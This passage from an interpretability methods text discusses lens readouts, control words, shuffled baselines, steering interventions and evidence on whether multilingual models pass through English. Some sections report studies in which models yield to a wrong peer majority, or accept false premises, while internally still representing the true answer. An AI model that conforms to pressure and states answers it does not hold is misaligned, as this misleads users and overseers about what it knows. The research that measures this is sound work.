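A good control word has the same built-in advantages as the word of interest but is unrelated to the prompt. Ni and Zou (2026) used such controls in *Silent Dissent* to study models that give in to a wrong majority. A model names the capital of the country with the Sagrada Familia, three scripted peers give a wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model then answers again. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain, the intermediate concept.

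At the position where the second answer begins, Ni and Zou checked whether the intermediate concept ranked among the lens's top 100 tokens. They then subtracted the result for a control, such as another country, which they drew at random from other facts of the same kind. Over a set of layers $B$, the score for one answer is

$$S = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell \in B}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[\text{rank}_\ell(\text{concept}) \le 100\big] - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{rank}_\ell(\text{control}) \le 100\big]\Big),$$

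where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If "Spain" reaches the top 100 at three of four layers and "Norway" at one, the score is 0.5. A lens that favoured all countries equally would score about zero.

The team chose the layers on a separate set of facts and registered the choice before collecting any test data. Otherwise, a researcher could search every layer until the word turned up. If an irrelevant word had a 5 per cent chance of reaching the top 100 at each of 30 independent layers, it would reach the top 100 in at least one layer 79 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but searching still inflates the success rate.

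The scores below are averages over answers in which the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in (%) | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens's lead without a rank cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 0.06 | Remains |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 0.00 | Vanishes |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 0.05 | Reverses slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.03 | 0.00 | Remains |

In three of the four models, the Jacobian lens finds the original intermediate concept well above the control while the model states the majority's answer. However, the way the team selected layers favours the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the team selected layers where the Jacobian lens had already beaten the logit lens on the development facts, so the test shows only that this lead persisted. For the other two models, the team selected layers using only the Jacobian lens's scores,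 which still gives that lens a mild advantage.

A control word does not rule out simple association. "Sagrada Familia" and "Spain" often occur together, so the landmark's name might make the country appear in the readout even if the model is not answering the question. Ni and Zou's evidence against this explanation comes from a condition in which a coordinator told the model to give the wrong answer whatever it believed. In three models, the score fell from between 0.48 and 0.79 when the model answered alone to 0.04 or less in this condition, although the landmark's name was still in the text. In Qwen3.5-4B it fell only from 0.73 to 0.25, so association may explain part of that model's score.

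In the same condition, the score was low even though the model had answered these questions correctly shortly before, so a low score does not mean the model lacks the knowledge. Before drawing conclusions from a word's absence, a researcher needs to test the readout on a case where the word should appear. Ni and Zou did this in an earlier version of the experiment, where they looked for the letter the model had chosen on a multiple-choice question while it followed an instruction to report a different one. The readout ranked the model's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Without this test, they might have concluded from the letter's absence after peer pressure that the majority had persuaded the model.

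### Shuffled prompts and untrained models

Shuffling pairs each readout with the word expected for a different prompt. If the lens lists "Spain" as often for questions about Norwegian landmarks as for questions about Spanish ones, the word carries no information about the prompt. Ni and Zou's control is nearly equivalent on average, because each control is the intermediate concept of another fact. But the 54 scored answers from Qwen3.5-4B involve only 18 different concepts. If the lens favours those 18, controls drawn from the full set will not cancel the bias, whereas shuffling within the 54 would. The score of 0.85 is probably too large for this to matter, since controls reached the top 100 only 2 to 5 per cent of the time on the development facts.

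Shuffling also detects lenses that return the same list for every prompt. The sparse variant of the Jacobian lens in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* would have failed this test, because the same nine filler tokens ranked first on all its prompts.

A more specific baseline keeps the text but drops the instruction. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept often ranked first in the Jacobian lens. It almost never did without the instruction, so the copied sentence alone does not explain the result. But the instruction also puts a related word into the prompt, such as "citrus" when the lens lists "orange", and the team found that merely mentioning a concept could raise it almost as much as telling the model to focus on it. For claims about deliberate control, a better baseline is therefore a prompt that mentions the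 concept without asking the model to think about it.

Numerical summaries also need baselines, because a measure can be nonzero even when there is no effect. *Surrogate Fidelity* measures how deleting a sentence from a prompt shifts a model's score for "true" relative to "false", and compares these shifts between models. The median squared correlation was 0.451, but it was still 0.175 after shuffling the shifts. In a layer-by-layer analysis, agreement at the last layer was about 0.40 for the true–false direction and 0.11 for random directions. About a quarter of the apparent agreement was therefore unrelated to the question the models were answering.

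Applying a readout to an untrained model can show how much of the result comes from the readout. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps, for instance, succeeded even on networks with random weights. This control is less useful for the logit lens, because an untrained model also has a random unembedding and would produce gibberish. A better test keeps the trained unembedding and final normalisation but feeds them random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the layer's states. Words that still dominate the list must come from the average state, the fixed token scores or the shape of the unembedding. With a tuned lens, the researcher should also train a new translator on the random vectors to see which words it learns to show by default.

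### A second lens

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, applied two lenses to Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, using the same prompts for both. They presented each of 25 facts in five ways, giving 125 prompts that contained a falsehood. The model usually resisted the falsehood, but when the question took it for granted, as in asking how many people live in "London, capital of France", the model gave a wrong answer for 18 of the 25 facts.

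Davide and Collovà counted a wrong answer as "suppressed" knowledge if the true word reached the lens's top ten between 61 and 94 per cent of the model's depth. Of 29 wrong answers, 25 met this criterion with the Jacobian lens and 21 with the logit lens. All four disagreements favoured the Jacobian lens, but four cases are too few to establish a difference (p = 0.125). In the first 35 per cent of the layers, the lenses disagreed on ten prompts. Six favoured the Jacobian lens and four the logit lens, a split that looks more like noise.

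The four disputed verdicts depend on the cutoff. The Jacobian lens ranked the true word eighth or ninth in these cases, and the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st. With a cutoff of 25, the logit lens would have found at least 25 suppressed answers and the Jacobian lens would still have found 25, so the gap would have disappeared. Ni and Zou found a similar pattern in Gemma. The Jacobian lens found the concept among the top 100 tokens far more often, but the logit lens separated the concept from its control slightly better when they compared ranks directly. A claim that one lens "misses" a concept should therefore include results at several cutoffs.

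Minerva's verdicts would also be stronger with a matched control. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens listed several competing painters at 16 per cent of the model's depth. If painters' names appear in the readout for any question about a painting, finding the right one in the top ten is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. Comparing its rank with those of equally famous painters would show whether the state favours the right painter in particular.

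Agreement between lenses is weaker evidence than agreement between independent instruments, because the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all share the same token rows, gain and fixed scores. Two independent instruments that each gave a false positive in 5 per cent of cases would both do so in only 0.25 per cent. But if a fault in the shared unembedding caused every false positive, two lenses would both give one in the same 5 per cent of cases, and the second lens would add no evidence. Near the output, the logit and Jacobian lenses are almost guaranteed to agree, because the Jacobian lens's matrix is close to the identity there.

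A second lens can still test for faults that the two lenses do not share. For example, *Surrogate Fidelity* found little change when tuned lenses replaced the logit lens, which suggests that drift did not cause its layer-by-layer results. This evidence is limited because the check was small, sampled few layers and used lenses that were trained by different amounts for different models. The check also could not detect a problem with the unembedding rows for "true" and "false", because both lenses use the same rows.

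### Changing the state

Interventions test whether the model uses the direction the lens found, but they need controls. In the 25 suppressed cases, Davide and Collovà removed the Jacobian lens's direction for the false word from Minerva's middle-to-late layers and let the model answer again. As one control, they removed a random direction instead. Two human annotators judged the new answers from both conditions without knowing which direction had been removed. For the other two controls, the team used an automatic text check, which can overcount corrections but found none.

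| Direction removed | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 22 | 11 |
| Random | 7 | 0 |
| Unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| True word | 12 | 0 |

Removing the true word's direction is the most useful control. It changed about half of the answers but corrected none, so disturbing the model is not enough to restore the true answer. Removing the false word's direction made three answers worse.

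The logit lens's direction for the false word worked about as well as the Jacobian lens's, restoring the true word in 12 cases, compared with 13, by an automatic count. The intervention supports the claim that these directions matter, but it cannot show which lens reads the state better. It also tests the false word, while the claim that the model suppressed knowledge concerns the true word.

When a model had given in, Ni and Zou added the Jacobian lens's direction for the original intermediate concept to one layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for a control concept and 6 per cent for random directions. The evidence from Qwen3.6-27B is weaker, with figures of 19, 9 and 5 per cent. They chose the strength of the intervention after seeing the results.

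The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Adding the original answer's own direction restored that answer in 66 to 98 per cent of cases across the four models, so the method could change their answers. The concept was about as readable in Gemma as in Qwen3.6-27B, but this test found no sign that Gemma could use it. Gemma may still use the concept at another position or through other directions.

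### Do multilingual models pass through English?

The claim that multilingual models pass through English in their middle layers is based in large part on a 2024 experiment by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, *Do Llamas Work in English?* The team studied three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" into "花". In other tasks, it had to repeat Chinese words or fill gaps in Chinese sentences. The team used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the probabilities of "花" and "flower" could be read directly from the logit lens.

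For translation and gap-filling, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. In the 80-layer model, English dominated from about layer 41 to layer 70, although neither the prompt nor the answer in the translation task contained any English.

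A general preference for English words cannot fully explain this result, because it would raise "snow" and "mountain" as much as "flower", and the lens gave the correct English word. Another explanation is that the state contains a concept without a language, and the unembedding turns it into English. Suppose one coordinate of the state records the concept of a flower and another records the target language. The unembedding row for "flower" is (2, −1) and the row for "花" is (1, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the state (3, 0), which contains no language information, gives logits of 6 and 3, so "flower" gets 95 per cent of their combined probability. If a later layer adds 4 to the language coordinate, the logits become 2 and 7, and "花" becomes far more probable. The lens therefore shows an English word at the earlier layer even though the model never represents the English word as such.

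Wendler and colleagues favour a similar explanation, proposing that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. In support, they measured how closely states align with the rows of the unembedding. Up to layer 70, this alignment was only about 20 per cent of the typical value for the rows themselves, so the English words describe a small part of the state.

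Tokenisation probably exaggerates the English lead in some languages. In the repetition task, Chinese rose alongside English, whereas English came first in the other languages tested. Every Chinese word in the experiment was a single token, but only 13 per cent of the Russian words were. But a lack of single-token words cannot explain the English lead in the translation task, because English led there even for the Chinese words.

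Trying a second lens does not settle whether there is an English stage. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens because it is trained to show the final, non-English word. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) did use it, generating short continuations from intermediate states and classifying their language. The raw logit lens gave much more probability to English, while the tuned lens favoured the languages relevant to the task. The paper notes that the tuned lens may be replacing intermediate evidence with the final language. A third estimate, from a statistical model of the states themselves, also favoured the task's languages. This is better evidence against an English stage because it does not use the unembedding. But a state can record which language the text is in while holding the concept in a form closer to English, so this result is compatible with the logit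 lens result.

The Jacobian lens can favour English because it averages over many texts. If nine in ten of them are English, a language-neutral concept will raise the English word in far more texts than the Chinese one. If the effect is equally strong in both languages and the remaining texts are all Chinese, the average effect will be nine times as large for the English word. Gurnee and colleagues' lens listed the English word "Spanish" while the model read a Spanish passage, and it clearly outperformed the logit lens on translation prompts. These results show that the lens can find language-related concepts, but English words in the readout are weak evidence about which language the model uses for processing. Refitting the lens on Chinese text would show how much the choice of texts affects the readout.

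Not all other models show English in their middle layers under the logit lens. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the start of three models' written reasoning. CAT-Thinking showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers, while Qwen-3 and Swallow showed many Chinese ones. The team inspected these tokens by hand, and each model has its own unembedding, which may have its own biases. Even so, the results show that the method does not automatically produce English in the middle layers.

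The best support for a shared space comes from tests that compare or change states. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) compares states without a lens and reports that inputs with similar meanings in different languages have similar states in the middle layers. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that steering a model works better with vectors built from English text than with vectors built from the target language. English vectors might be cleaner because the model has seen more English, but English would still give better control over the model's concepts. Using the logit lens, the same study found that content words often pass through English-like states, while other words do not.

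*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combined the logit lens with activation patching, which copies states between runs. On English-to-Norwegian Nynorsk prompts, the lens's probability for English function words rose from about 0.01 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. For Russian, the probability of Cyrillic script stayed at 0.10 or below until layer 23 and reached 0.97 by layer 33. Patching showed the same order, with the model defaulting to English and other major Latin-script languages before switching to the target language. However, English was the source language in these examples, so some of the English may come from the prompt.

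In models trained mostly on English, the middle layers often represent a meaning in a form closer to English output words than to those of the target language. The representation moves closer to the target language's words only in the late layers. This does not show that the models "think in English", in the sense of first producing an English word and then translating it. Swapping "flower" for another English word would not settle the question, because it would also change the concept. A better test would remove only what distinguishes "flower" from "花" in the middle layers. The model's Chinese answers should get worse if it depends on an English stage, and barely change if the concept is independent of language.
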